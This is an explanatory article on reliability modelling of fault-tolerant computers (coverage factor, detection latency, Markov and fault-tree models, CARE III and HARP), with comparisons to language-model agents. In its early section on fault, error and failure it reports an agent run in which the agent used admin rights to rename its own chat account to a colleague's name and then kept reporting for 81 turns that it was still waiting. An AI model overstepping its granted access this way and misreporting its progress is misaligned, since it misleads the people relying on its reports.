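# Imperfect Fault Coverage and Detection Latency in Markov Reliability Models

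## Faults, errors, redundancy and Markov models

A fault-tolerant computer system keeps working after part of its hardware or software goes wrong. Flight controls, telephone exchanges, bank computers and satellites rely on such designs, and their reliability requirements can be extreme. In *Techniques for Modeling the Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, Butler and Johnson (1995) cite a common requirement that flight-critical avionics have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers cannot confirm such a figure by running computers until enough of them fail, so they build a mathematical model of the system, measure or estimate its parameters, and compute the reliability.

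Those parameters include the coverage factor, the probability that a system recovers given that a fault has occurred, and the detection latency, the time an error goes unflagged. *Dependability analysis of fault-tolerant systems* (Bobbio, 1990) traces the coverage factor to work at IBM from 1969. Both quantities are also relevant to language-model agents, programs in which a large language model works through a task by repeatedly choosing an action and reading the result. An agent that goes wrong at step 10 and discovers it at step 60 is in much the same position as a computer with an undetected bad memory cell.

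### Fault, error and failure

Reliability engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, which everyday speech treats as synonyms. Their standard definitions come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is an event that occurs when the service a system delivers departs from the correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error. That qualifier matters because somebody has to decide how far back to trace the causes.

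Suppose a burst of radiation flips one bit in a bank computer's memory. The radiation is the fault, the wrong bit in a stored balance is the error, and the failure occurs when a customer's statement shows the wrong amount. Many errors never cause a failure. For example, the program may write a new balance over the damaged word before anything reads it. The error is latent while the wrong bit is present but undetected.

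Whether an event is called a fault or a failure depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. A memory chip's failure is a fault in the computer that contains it. Similarly, a wrong sentence from a language model is a failure of the model and a fault in the agent built around it, which may still catch the mistake.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent run that contains a fault, errors and a failure. In a simulated software company, the agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, over the company chat where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent was logged in to the chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of searching the directory for Alex, sent the question to a different colleague, and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting.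 The fault is the decision to rename the account. The errors are the false name in the user directory and the agent's belief that Alex had received the question. The failure is that the run ended with no repository and no server. Two observations during the run contained evidence of the mistake, but nothing flagged it.

### Redundancy

The usual defence against faults is redundancy, which means building in more than the job needs. For example, several computers can do the same work and vote on the result. With three computers, a majority vote masks a wrong output from any one of them. Butler and Johnson use a failure rate of one per 10,000 hours for each computer. At that rate, a single computer has about a one in 1,000 chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A voting trio has about a three in a million chance, provided the computers fail independently and the voter works.

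A cheaper way to tolerate faults is to run one module and keep a spare. According to Johnson's *An Introduction to the Design and Analysis of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, a check must then detect the error, the system must locate the faulty module and remove it from operation, and the spare must start and take over. Any of these steps can fail. If the error goes undetected, the system fails without using the spare. Comparing the outputs of two identical modules can reveal that one is faulty, but not which one, and a broken comparator can hide every later fault. An unpowered spare saves electricity but takes time to start, which is tolerable in a satellite but may not be in a chemical plant.

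Adding spares therefore helps only up to a point. *Hybrid reliability modeling of fault-tolerant computer systems* argues that designers can provide enough redundancy to make running out of spares unlikely, and the major cause of failure then becomes the inability to detect and isolate faults and reconfigure correctly. Voting does not avoid this problem. Avižienis and colleagues point out that masking conceals the gradual loss of redundancy, so a voting trio with one failed member looks healthy from outside until a second fails. They note that, in practice, designers generally add error detection to masking for this reason.

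### Hazard rates and Markov chains

Reliability calculations start from the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. If 1,000 working components each have a hazard rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, one fails about every ten hours at first. When 500 are left, one fails about every twenty hours, but the hazard rate is the same because it is measured per surviving component.

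The hazard rate of electronics typically starts high as weak parts fail, stays roughly flat for most of the useful life, and climbs again as parts wear out. In the flat stretch, with a constant rate λ, the probability of surviving to time t is e^(−λt). This exponential law is the only one with a constant hazard. Under it, a component that has run for a year is exactly as likely to survive the next hour as a new one.

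A Markov chain extends the idea to a system with several conditions, or states. What happens next depends only on the present state, not on how the system got there or how long ago. Some states are absorbing, meaning the system never leaves them. Butler and Johnson use the term "death state" for an absorbing state that represents system failure.

The smallest chain that is useful here has three states: correct, in error, and failed. Wang and colleagues draw it for agents under the names clean, contaminated and irreversibly failed. At each step a correct system slips into error with probability q. A system in error returns to correct with probability r, fails for good with probability b, and otherwise stays in error. With q = 0.03 and b = 0.05, which are illustrative values from their paper and not measurements, and r = 0.25, the probabilities for one step are:

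| State now | Correct next | In error next | Failed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0 |
| In error | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the system starts in the correct state, it is in error after one step with probability 0.03. After two steps, it is correct with probability 0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.25, or about 0.948, in error with probability about 0.050, and failed with probability 0.0015. Repeating the multiplication gives the probabilities at any later step.

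The weakness is in the middle row, which gives an error the same 25% chance of repair on its first step as on its fiftieth. This makes the chain materially wrong if an old error is harder to undo than a fresh one because later work depends on it. A semi-Markov model removes the restriction by letting the chance of leaving a state depend on the time already spent in it. Computer engineers needed this early. Butler and Johnson report that measured recovery times do not follow the exponential law, so they label recovery transitions with a distribution of times instead of a single rate. The resulting model is much harder to solve.

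*Measuring the Unmeasurable (2026)* presents a method for testing whether a plain Markov chain is good enough to model agents. The method sorts the steps of recorded runs into states, estimates the transition probabilities by counting, and gives the chain two absorbing states, success and failure. It then tests whether knowing the previous state as well as the current one improves the fit, and whether the predicted times to success match the observed ones. On seven controlled sets of runs, with half of each set held back for testing, the predicted probability of success by a given step was never off by more than 0.053. This is a good fit, but the paper leaves raw runs from two widely used agent benchmarks, SWE-bench and τ-bench, for future work. Latent errors are also hard to study with this method, because the states come from visible features such as the type of tool or an error code, and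 an agent that has made an undetected error can look the same as one that has not. The paper does not aim to recover every hidden state.

### Coverage and detection latency

The coverage factor, c, is the probability that the system recovers, given that a fault has occurred. It does not measure how often faults occur. Johnson distinguishes coverage of detection, location, containment and recovery, and notes that the unqualified word usually means recovery. Engineers usually estimate c by listing the possible faults and calculating the share the system handles. If it recovers from 950 of 1,000 listed faults, c is 0.95. Johnson warns that such an estimate is meaningless unless the types of fault are stated with it, and Avižienis and colleagues add that the list may be wrong, since real faults may not behave as the designers assumed.

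In one of Johnson's examples, a single computer has a constant failure rate. When it fails, it shuts down safely with probability c and fails dangerously otherwise. The probability that it has not failed dangerously therefore falls over time from 1 towards c. More reliable components slow this fall but do not change the limit.

Detection latency is the time, or the number of agent steps, from when an error arises to when something flags it. Johnson's textbook uses a similar term, "error latency", for the time from the error to the resulting failure. To prevent that failure, detection must happen early enough to leave time for the repair.

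Coverage depends on detection latency because an error must be caught before it causes a failure. For example, a check that catches a latent error with probability 0.2 at each step would catch every error given unlimited time. If errors become failures after five steps, it catches 1 − 0.8⁵ of them in time, or about 67%. With ten steps, it catches about 89%. A coverage figure without a deadline can therefore overstate how well a slow detector performs.

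Butler and Johnson build such a deadline into their model of three voting computers. After one computer fails, the system needs time to identify and remove it. If a second computer fails before then, the voter can no longer distinguish good results from bad, and the model counts the system as failed. The rates r and b compete similarly in the three-state chain, where an error ends in recovery with probability r/(r + b), which is 0.83 for the numbers in the table. Halving the recovery rate to r = 0.125 lowers this probability to 0.71.

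Many models nevertheless treat c as a constant. Johnson acknowledges that the chance of detecting a fault may well increase with the time since it occurred, and says the constant is used to simplify the analysis. This assumption may do little harm for hardware that recovers in a fraction of a second, but it is much harder to justify for an agent that can carry a mistake through dozens of steps.

### Trajectories and the simplest baseline

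An agent's trajectory is the full record of its run. Wang and colleagues write it as an alternating sequence of states, actions and observations. The state includes the text the agent is working from and any files and databases it has changed. Each step consists of some reasoning, an action and the resulting observation. Steps need to be counted with some care because not every logged event is an agent action. The log of the Alex Turner run has 201 events but only 98 agent actions, and just two of those actions changed anything outside the agent.

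The simplest model of a long run assumes that a task needs N independent steps, each correct with probability p. The chance that every step is correct is then p^N. Reliability engineers call this a series system, in which every part must work for the whole to work. At p = 0.99, the chance of success falls below one half at 69 steps and is about 37% at 100. At p = 0.999, it takes 693 steps to fall below one half. Small gains in accuracy per step allow much longer runs, which is why the formula is popular.

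It rests on assumptions that often don't hold for agents. A constant p means a constant hazard of going wrong, but in real runs the hazard may depend on the task and on everything that has happened so far. N is not fixed either. Wang and colleagues observe that repeated failures can stretch a task from twenty operations to eighty, so errors may cause long runs as well as result from them.

Most importantly, p^N leaves out recovery. It gives the probability of a run with no mistakes, but a task can succeed despite mistakes. In the three-state chain, p^N corresponds to r = 0, and Wang and colleagues calculate that raising r to 0.25 increases the chance of being correct at step 100 from about 0.05 to about 0.6.

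In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that 69.5% of agent runs with a first mistake never recovered to solve the task. The other 30.5% did recover, but would all be counted as failures under p^N. Language models made these judgements, though two independent judges agreed reasonably well. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that in agents that make production decisions, accuracy per step never recovered after an error, so errors acted as absorbing states and spread silently. The p^N baseline describes this case best, but even here its constant hazard looks doubtful because first errors clustered early in the run.

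Agents also fit the engineers' model poorly because they can recover without any visible detection, whereas a standby spare takes over only after something has detected the fault. *When to Intervene? (2026)* annotates the onset of an error, its recognition and the agent's own recovery separately. In one of its examples, an agent that had been browsing redundantly during a web task carried on reasoning about the task, and the problem went away without the agent ever diagnosing it. The closest equivalent in a computer is a damaged memory word that a program happens to overwrite. The detection latency of such an error may not be measurable, even though the time to recovery is.

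## Theory: how imperfect coverage limits redundant systems

*Reliability, Availability, and Serviceability of IBM Computer Systems* (Hsiao, Carter and colleagues, 1981) describes an early machine with a standby spare, the vacuum-tube computer of the SAGE air-defence system. One of its two central computers processed the radar scans while the other tested itself and periodically received copies of the first one's memory. When hardware checks or test programs detected an error, software switched to the standby.

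Bouricius, Carter and Schneider of IBM analysed systems with standby spares in a 1969 conference paper, *Reliability Modeling Techniques for Self-Repairing Computer Systems*. According to Bobbio, they reduced the recovery strategy to one number, the coverage factor, and showed that system reliability depended heavily on it. The idea may be slightly older. Bavuso (1979), in *Trends in Reliability Modeling Technology for Fault Tolerant Systems*, cites Roth and colleagues (1967) for it, and Bouricius, Carter and colleagues (1971), in *Reliability Modeling for Fault-Tolerant Computers*, summarise four years of their own work.

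### Two units without repair

Suppose two identical units are both running, either can do the job alone, and each fails at a constant rate λ. The first fault arrives at rate 2λ, because either unit can fail. With probability c, the system removes the faulty unit and continues with the other, which then fails at rate λ. With probability 1 − c, the first fault brings the whole system down.

Both units are still working at time t with probability e^(−2λt). For the system to be running on one unit at time t, the first fault must have come at some earlier time s, the system must have recovered from it, and the remaining unit must have lasted from s to t. Integrating over all values of s gives 2c(e^(−λt) − e^(−2λt)). The reliability is the sum of the two probabilities:

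R(t) = e^(−2λt) + 2c(e^(−λt) − e^(−2λt))

The first fault takes 1/(2λ) to arrive on average, and with probability c the remaining unit adds another 1/λ, so the mean life is (1/2 + c)/λ. Even with perfect coverage, the second unit only lengthens the mean life by half. Its real value is in short missions. Take λt = 0.001, which could be a unit that fails once in 10,000 hours on average, used for ten hours:

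| Coverage | Probability that the pair fails |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 |
| 0.99 | 0.00002 |
| 0.9 | 0.0002 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 |

A single unit fails with probability 0.001. A redundant pair with perfect coverage is a thousand times less likely to fail, but if the system doesn't recover from one fault in a hundred, the pair is only about fifty times less likely to fail.

Let q be the probability that a given unit in a redundant pair fails during the mission, and let c be the coverage, the probability that the system recovers when one unit fails. The pair fails if both units fail, which has probability q², or if exactly one fails and the system doesn't recover, which has probability 2q(1 − q)(1 − c). When the units are reliable, q² is so small that even a slight shortfall in coverage contributes more to the failure probability. For q ≈ 0.001, the second term exceeds the first once c falls below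 about 0.9995.

At c = 1/2, the formula for R(t) reduces to e^(−λt), so the pair is exactly as reliable as a single unit at all times. Two running units have a first fault at twice the rate of one, so the system must survive half of these faults to match a single unit. If c is below 1/2, the pair is less reliable than a single unit. There is no such threshold if the spare is switched off and cannot fail before it is needed. The reliability is then e^(−λt)(1 + cλt), so any coverage above zero improves on a single unit, provided the switching equipment adds no faults of its own.

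### When another unit makes things worse

The same trade-off decides how many units to install. With n running units, any one of which is enough, the system fails with probability of about n(1 − c)q + qⁿ. The second term is the chance of losing every unit, and it shrinks quickly as n grows. The first is the chance of a fault that the system cannot handle, and it grows with every unit because each is one more thing that can go wrong. For q = 0.01, the exact numbers of system failures per million missions are:

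| Units | c = 0.99 | c = 0.999 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 298 | 120 | 100 |
| 3 | 301 | 31 | 1 |
| 4 | 400 | 40 | 0.01 |

Two units are best at c = 0.99, though only narrowly, and three are best at c = 0.999. As a rule of thumb, a third unit helps only if 1 − c is smaller than q, and a fourth only if 1 − c is smaller than q². Better components therefore make extra units harder to justify. If q falls to 0.001, a third unit helps only if coverage is above about 0.999.

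Amari, Dugan and Misra (1999), in *Optimal reliability of systems subject to imperfect fault-coverage*, worked out policies for maximising reliability in a much wider class of systems: parallel units, series and parallel combinations, systems that need k of their n units, and majority voting. Their results allow for units that differ, a limit on the number of spares, and common causes that disable several units at once. Amari, Pham and Dill (2004), in *Optimal design of k-out-of-n:G subsystems subjected to imperfect fault-coverage*, added cost to the problem.

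The best number of components is usually small. *Achievable Limits on the Reliability of k-out-of-n:G Systems* (2008) compares two ways of modelling coverage, over a wide range of realistic coverage values and fairly reliable components. The optimum is two components if each has its own coverage value, as in the table above, and four if the system mainly relies on voting to choose between them.

When coverage is imperfect, adding a redundant component can make a system slightly less reliable. In the flight-control study *Reliability of Fault Tolerant Control Systems*, Wu used coverage values from test data for a group of identical computer interfaces. Majority voting covered 99.2% of failures with four working interfaces and 99% with three. With two, the system could only compare them, and coverage fell to 89%. With one, which monitored itself, coverage was 75%. Wu proved that, for values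 like these, the first failure accounts for nearly all of the risk. The group therefore fails with probability of about n(1 − c)q, where n is the number of interfaces, c is the coverage of the first failure, and q is the probability that a given interface fails. With q = 0.0001, that is 3.2 in a million for four interfaces and 3.0 in a million for three. Wu's numerical analysis of the larger system also found it slightly more reliable with three interfaces than with four.

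Coverage of damage to the aircraft's control surfaces mattered far more. Wu calculated that the probability of losing control was about 10⁻¹⁰ at 100% coverage and about 10⁻⁶, ten times the permitted level, at 85%.

Bavuso modelled a fault-tolerant multiprocessor with ten processors, five buses and either eight or ten memory modules. He was surprised to find that the version with ten modules was more likely to fail. He attributed this to the extra hardware, which made another fault during a recovery more likely, and his model treated every such fault as fatal. The real machine could survive many of these faults, and he noted that a more realistic model would favour redundancy more. The result therefore depends heavily on which faults the modeller counts as fatal, and it is weak evidence that the real machine had too much memory.

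A voting system can often survive a fault that it never detects, as long as the other units outvote the faulty one. De Florio, Deconinck and Lauwereins (1998), in *A Software Tool Combining Fault Masking with User-Defined Recovery Strategies*, analysed three voting units with one spare. In their model, an unhandled fault in one of the three leaves a faulty unit in the vote but does not stop the system. If r is the reliability of one unit, the reliability of the system is

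3r² − 2r³ + (6c − 3c²)[r(1 − r)]²

The first two terms are the reliability of three voting units without a spare, and the rest is the spare's contribution, which is positive for any c above zero. The bracket 6c − 3c² equals 3 − 3(1 − c)², so the loss from imperfect coverage is proportional to (1 − c)². At r = 0.99, three voting units without a spare fail in 298 of every million missions. Adding a spare reduces this to about 4 if coverage is 1 or 0.99, about 7 if it is 0.9, and about 77 if it is 0.5.

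De Florio and colleagues state that further spares would keep improving reliability, but they derive the formula for only one spare. The optimum of four units in *Achievable Limits* suggests that adding units eventually stops helping. Their formula does show that a modest coverage factor is much less damaging when the system keeps running after an unhandled fault.

### Repair and its ceiling

Telephone exchanges ran for years, so technicians had to replace failed units while the others carried the load. Arnold (1973), in *The Concept of Coverage and Its Effect on the Reliability Model*, studied such systems at Bell Telephone Laboratories. A duplicated system should go out of service only after two faults, but some single faults can generally stop it too. Arnold showed that even a small number of these can severely shorten the mean time to failure and increase the expected downtime of an otherwise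 very reliable system.

The two-unit model needs only one change to include repair. While the system is running on one unit, technicians restore the other at rate μ. First faults still arrive at rate 2λ. A fraction 1 − c of them are fatal immediately. After each of the others, the second unit and the repair are in a race, and the second unit fails first with probability λ/(λ + μ). The system therefore fails at a rate of about

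2λ[(1 − c) + cλ/(λ + μ)]

Faster repair shrinks only the second term. Once 1 − c is well above λ/μ, the first term dominates and there is little left to gain. Suppose each unit fails once in 10,000 hours on average. The mean time to system failure, in years, is:

| Coverage | One-hour repair | Half-hour repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,710 | 11,420 |
| 0.999 | 519 | 544 |
| 0.99 | 56.5 | 56.8 |
| 0.95 | 11.4 | 11.4 |

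If coverage is perfect, halving the repair time doubles the system's mean life. At c = 0.99, it adds about three months to a mean life of 56 years. Even with instant repair, the mean life could not exceed 1/(2λ(1 − c)), which at c = 0.99 is fifty times the mean life of a single unit. Raising coverage from 0.99 to 0.999 would extend the system's mean life far more than any improvement in repair.

Sanders (2006), in *Computer System Analysis*, uses the same model to show that a change of 0.001 in coverage can cut the benefit of duplication by a factor of ten. This holds for the one-hour repairs in the table, where λ/μ is 0.0001. If repairs took ten hours, the same change would only halve the benefit, because overlapping faults would already account for much of the risk.

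### Putting coverage into fault trees

A Markov chain needs a state for every relevant combination of working and failed parts, so the number of states soon becomes unmanageable. Bavuso's multiprocessor model had 865 states after conservative assumptions reduced it from roughly ten million.

Fault trees are a more compact alternative. The analyst starts from system failure and works down through AND and OR gates to failures of individual components. The tree yields cut sets, which are combinations of component failures that cause the system to fail. For two redundant units A and B with perfect coverage, the only cut set is the failure of both.

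Doyle, Dugan and Patterson-Hine (1995), in *A combinatorial approach to modeling imperfect coverage*, extended this method by adding cut sets for uncovered failures. Each unit now has three possible conditions. It works with probability 1 − q, has a covered failure with probability cq, and has an uncovered failure with probability (1 − c)q. The pair fails if either unit has an uncovered failure or if both have covered ones:

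1 − [1 − (1 − c)q]² + (cq)²

With q = 0.01 and c = 0.99, this gives 298 failures per million missions, the same as the Markov model. Engineers had previously thought that imperfect coverage required a Markov solution. For systems too large to solve exactly, the method of Doyle and colleagues can stop early and give upper and lower bounds.

A plain fault tree works best when components fail independently and the order of events does not matter. Neither condition holds if a failed bus makes three healthy memory modules unreachable. *Combinatorial Reliability Analysis of Imperfect Coverage Systems Subject to Functional Dependence* (Xing, Morrissette and Dugan, 2014) addresses this kind of dependence. *Reliability of systems subjected to imperfect fault coverage* (Levitin, Ng and colleagues, 2013) reviews this family of methods and also considers models in which coverage depends on the system's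 performance. Repair is still hard to model with a fault tree because the result depends on whether the repair finishes before the next fault.

### How far to trust a single coverage factor

All of these calculations treat c as a known constant. The two-unit formula is linear in c, so it gives the right answer when c is an average over different types of fault. Suppose that 90% of faults are easy, with a coverage of 0.999, and 10% are hard, with a coverage of 0.9. The average is then 0.989. But if the share of hard faults rises to 20%, the average falls to 0.979 and the system becomes almost twice as likely to fail, although its recovery mechanism is the same.

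*Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) examines this problem for a program with a separate checker that inspects its output. A coding agent with a test suite is a similar arrangement. For a given fault and input, the checker either catches the wrong output or misses it. Its coverage is an average over many cases, so it depends on which faults the program has and which inputs it receives. In a new environment, coverage could in principle take any value from 0 to 1. Popov and Strigini consider the extremes unlikely, but they object to reusing a coverage figure in a new setting without an argument that it still holds.

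They also describe an easy mistake in estimating c, which is to average the checker's coverage across types of input without weighting by how many failures each type produces. Suppose half of the inputs are easy and half are hard. The program fails on 1% of the easy inputs, and the checker catches 90% of those failures. It fails on 9% of the hard inputs, and the checker catches 50% of those failures. The simple average of the two coverage figures is 70%, but most failures occur on hard inputs, so the checker catches only 54% of all failures. Undetected failures occur on 2.3% of inputs, whereas the simple average predicts 1.5%. The simple average can be too high or too low, depending on whether the checker is weak or strong on the inputs where the program fails most, so it is not a safe bound.

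For the same reason, fixing a bug can make the combined system less safe. If the checker always caught the old bug, and the fix introduces a rarer one that the checker misses, the program fails less often but more of its failures go undetected.

The term qⁿ also rests on the assumption that units fail independently. This is reasonable for random hardware faults in units with separate power and cooling, but much less so for software. Popov and Strigini cite experiments and theory showing that separately developed versions of a program do not fail independently. In the theory, this is because some inputs are harder than others for everyone. If two versions each fail on 1% of inputs, and all the failures fall in the hardest tenth, each version fails on 10% of that tenth. Even if their failures within it are independent, both versions fail on 0.1% of all inputs, compared with 0.01% under full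 independence. At c = 0.99, these shared failures would be more than five times as likely as uncovered ones, so improving coverage would be the wrong priority.

Finally, c may change with time. Bavuso expected this in aircraft because computers monitor themselves more closely during critical phases of a flight, and because undetected faults can build up, leaving fewer good units when the next fault arrives. He therefore wanted coverage to be a function of time in the next generation of NASA's reliability software.

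It is less clear how much detail such a function needs. *Estimation of time-dependent coverage* confirms that latency can have an extremely important effect on dependability. It also finds that the shape of the latency distribution matters little in systems that eventually handle nearly all faults, and it proposes a simple exponential distribution for them. A constant c can therefore be adequate for these systems if it counts only the recoveries that happen in time. Engineers can calculate this c from the distribution of recovery times. The finding does not extend to systems in which a sizeable share of errors is never detected.

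## Theory: modelling fault arrival and fault handling separately

The formulas so far take the coverage factor as given. Trivedi and Geist (1981), in *A Tutorial on the CARE III Approach to Reliability Modeling*, warn that this factor is extremely difficult to estimate. They therefore derive it from simpler quantities, such as how quickly a fault produces errors and how many of those errors the system catches. The derivation requires a fault-handling model, which follows one fault from its occurrence to recovery or system failure.

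### Two time scales

A single Markov chain could model both the arrival and the handling of faults, but it would be what engineers call stiff. According to Bobbio, stiffness arises when some of a model's time constants are very short compared with the period under study. A component in a flight computer typically runs for thousands of hours before it fails, while the computer handles a fault in milliseconds or seconds. An ordinary numerical solver moves forward in small time steps, and the calculation becomes unstable unless the steps are about as short as the fastest process. If recovery takes a millisecond, a ten-hour flight needs tens of millions of steps, even though most flights have no fault.

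Special solvers for stiff equations ease this problem, but they do not reduce the number of states. If a system has 1,000 configurations of working and failed parts, and a fault can be at any of ten stages of handling, the chain may need about 10,000 states. Geist estimates in *Sufficiency and Necessity in Reliability Modeling* that a sufficiently detailed model can need 100,000 to a million states, with rates that differ by seven or eight orders of magnitude.

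The Charles Stark Draper Laboratory faced this difficulty in the 1970s with FTMP, the Fault-Tolerant Multiprocessor, a computer for aircraft. FTMP's processors, memories and buses worked in groups of three, and hardware voters compared their outputs. Stiffler, Bryant and Guccione (1979) report in *CARE III Final Report, Phase I, Volume I* that the laboratory kept its Markov model to 146 states by counting more than two undetected faults, or more than three faults in total, as a system failure. The model still took so much computer time that it gave results for only the first second of operation. An 11-state version covered the first 40 seconds, and longer missions required extrapolation.

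Behavioral decomposition separates the fast fault-handling events from the slow events, such as the arrival of new faults. The analyst first solves the fault-handling model to find the probability of each outcome. These probabilities then go into a second model, which contains only the slow events and treats the handling of each fault as instantaneous. In the example above, the analyst solves one model with ten states and another with 1,000 instead of a single model with 10,000.

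### From a fault to an outcome

Trivedi and Geist work through a fault-handling model for an intermittent fault, such as a loose connection. The fault starts out active, which means that it can produce errors. It may become benign for a while, so that the circuit works correctly, and then become active again. While it is active, the system may detect it directly, at rate δ, or it may produce an error, at rate ρ. The system detects a proportion q of these errors. The rest reach the output, and the model counts this as a system failure. The probability that the system eventually detects the fault is

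c = (δ + qρ)/(δ + ρ)

Suppose the system detects 90% of faults before they produce an error, and catches 90% of the errors that the other faults produce. Coverage is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.99.

The formula does not include the rates at which the fault becomes benign and active again, so a fault that is benign for long periods has the same coverage as one that is always active, but a longer detection latency. The longer latency is harmless as long as nothing else goes wrong, but it leaves more time for a second fault to arrive.

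Detection does not complete the recovery, because the system must still decide what to do with the component. Bavuso, Rothmann and colleagues (1994), in *HiRel*, describe the more general scheme in HARP, the Hybrid Automated Reliability Predictor, a program that Duke University developed with NASA. Its fault-handling models have up to four exits:

- **Transient restoration:** the system recovers from a temporary fault and keeps the component.
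- **Permanent coverage:** the system removes the component and continues without it. It may do this unnecessarily, if it mistakes a temporary fault for a permanent one.
- **Single-point failure:** the fault brings down the system by itself.
- **Near-coincident fault:** a second fault interferes before the system has finished handling the first.

In HARP's most detailed model, the system first assumes that a detected fault is transient and tries to recover from it. If it has to attempt recovery too many times, it tries to locate the faulty component and reconfigure without it. The user specifies the maximum number of recovery attempts, the probability that each operation succeeds, and the distribution of the time each operation takes.

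Fault-handling models are usually semi-Markov because they have to account for how long each recovery step has been running. If a restart always takes about two seconds, its chance of ending in the next millisecond depends on how long ago it began, not on the time since takeoff. *The SURE Reliability Analysis Program* (Butler, 1986) cites the Draper Laboratory's experiments on FTMP as evidence that real recovery times are not exponential. An analyst can approximate a non-exponential distribution by replacing one state with a series of exponential ones, but this makes the chain larger. Decomposition confines the semi-Markov calculation to a small fault-handling model, so the model of fault arrivals can remain an ordinary Markov chain.

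### Three units, then two, then one

Geist applies the method to a computer with three voting units. After one fault it continues with two units, and after another with one. Each unit fails at a constant rate λ. Let c1 be the probability that the system recovers from the first fault, and c2 the probability that it recovers from the second. At time t, the system is working with

- three units with probability e^(−3λt),
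- two units with probability 3c1(e^(−2λt) − e^(−3λt)),
- one unit with probability 3c1c2(e^(−λt) − 2e^(−2λt) + e^(−3λt)).

Adding these and collecting terms gives the reliability:

R(t) = e^(−3λt)(1 − 3c1 + 3c1c2) + e^(−2λt)(3c1 − 6c1c2) + e^(−λt)(3c1c2)

On a ten-hour flight with λt = 0.001, as in the two-unit example, c1 might be 0.9999 and c2 only 0.99, because a vote among three units identifies the faulty one more reliably than a comparison of two. The system then fails in about 330 of every billion flights. About 300 of these failures come from an unhandled first fault, 30 from an unhandled second fault, and one from the loss of all three units. Halving 1 − c1 would prevent about 150 failures, whereas perfect handling of the second fault would prevent only about 30.

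In Geist's version of the example, recovery always succeeds unless another fault arrives first, so c1 and c2 depend only on the failure rate and the distribution of recovery times.

### Why instantaneous recovery understates reliability

The decomposed model is an approximation because it treats recovery as instantaneous. *Conservativeness of Reliability Estimates Based on Instantaneous Coverage* (McGough, Smotherman and Trivedi, 1985) showed that this model gives a lower bound on the reliability of the full model.

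Every route to system failure is a sequence of faults and recoveries. The approximation keeps the same sequences with the same probabilities but removes the time spent recovering. Each failure therefore happens at the same time as in the full model or earlier, so more failures fall within the mission. For example, if a recovery never takes more than one second and the system can go through at most two, the approximate failure probability for a ten-hour flight lies between the true value for ten hours and the true value for ten hours and two seconds.

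This argument holds for any distribution of recovery times, provided that the exit probabilities allow for slow events that can interrupt a recovery and the model includes every significant way the system can fail. The result compares only two models, so it cannot correct a mistake that both contain. Bavuso and colleagues note that no theorem covers systems whose component failure rates change with time, although nobody had yet demonstrated a practical system for which the estimate was too optimistic. HARP's automatic calculation also requires that failure rates do not rise as components fail, as they might if the remaining components carried a heavier load.

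The error shrinks as the gap between the two time scales widens. For a system with two groups of three processors, Bavuso and colleagues report that the approximation was about 80% too pessimistic when recovery took about as long as the expected life of a processor. The error fell to 6% with a gap of one order of magnitude and to 0.5% with a gap of two. Highly reliable computers typically have a gap of six or more orders of magnitude, so the error is negligible compared with the uncertainty in component failure rates, which Bavuso and colleagues say can be wrong by hundreds or even thousands of percent.

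Language-model agents do not have such a gap. In the illustrative three-state chain from Wang and colleagues, an error arises about once in 33 steps and lasts a little over three steps on average. One in six errors ends in failure, so treating errors as instantaneous gives a constant failure probability of 0.03/6, or 0.005, per step. Over 100 steps, this predicts that 39% of runs fail, compared with 36% in the full chain. If errors lasted ten times as long, with the same proportion ending in failure, the approximation would still predict 39%, but the full chain would give 19%. The approximation is still a valid bound, but it is too loose to be much use when errors last dozens of steps.

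### CARE III and HARP

NASA paid for several programs to do these calculations. Raytheon developed CARE III, the third version of its Computer-Aided Reliability Estimation program, for systems such as FTMP and SIFT. SIFT (Software Implemented Fault Tolerance) was a computer under development at SRI International. Its processors ran each task in groups, typically of three, and compared their results in software. When a majority of a group identified a processor as faulty, the system reconfigured.

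CARE III models fault handling as taking time. It merges the states that have the same number of faults, keeping only the distinction between a system that is still working and one that has failed because of imperfect coverage. It then uses the fault-handling model to calculate the rate at which a working system fails. This rate changes with time because a system with one fault may still be handling it or may have dealt with it long ago.

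NASA held a peer review of CARE III in September 1980. Trivedi and Clary (1980), in *Validation Methods Research for Fault-Tolerant Avionics and Control Systems Sub-working Group Meeting*, report that the participants unanimously found the method mathematically sound, but also identified some limits. CARE III measures component age from the start of the mission, which doesn't work if technicians replace components during the mission. It also simplifies the calculation of coverage failures by using state probabilities that assume perfect coverage, which may be inaccurate for less reliable systems or longer missions. In Trivedi and Geist's two-unit example, this simplification overstates the probability of a coverage failure by a factor of about 1/c when fault handling is fast, making it 1% too high at c = 0.99 and twice the correct value at c = 0.5.

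HARP grew out of this review, and the first test sites received a working version in 1985. The user describes fault arrival as a fault tree or a Markov chain, then chooses a fault-handling model for each type of component. The simplest option is to enter the exit probabilities directly, which is useful early in a design, when there are no measurements. Other options add recovery times, as a standard distribution or a histogram of measured values. HARP also includes a version of the CARE III model and the detailed model with repeated recovery attempts, which it solves by simulation.

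### XHARP and the cost of pessimism

HARP counts a near-coincident fault, one that interrupts recovery from an earlier fault, as a system failure, even if the real system could survive it. This can cause a much larger error than the assumption of instantaneous recovery. Geist's extension, XHARP, allows an interrupted recovery to lead to any state, including one where the system still works.

Geist compared HARP and XHARP on a system with two groups of three processors, in which a second fault in the same group disables only that group. For a 100-hour mission, HARP overestimated the system's failure probability by 20.6% and XHARP overestimated it by 0.001%.

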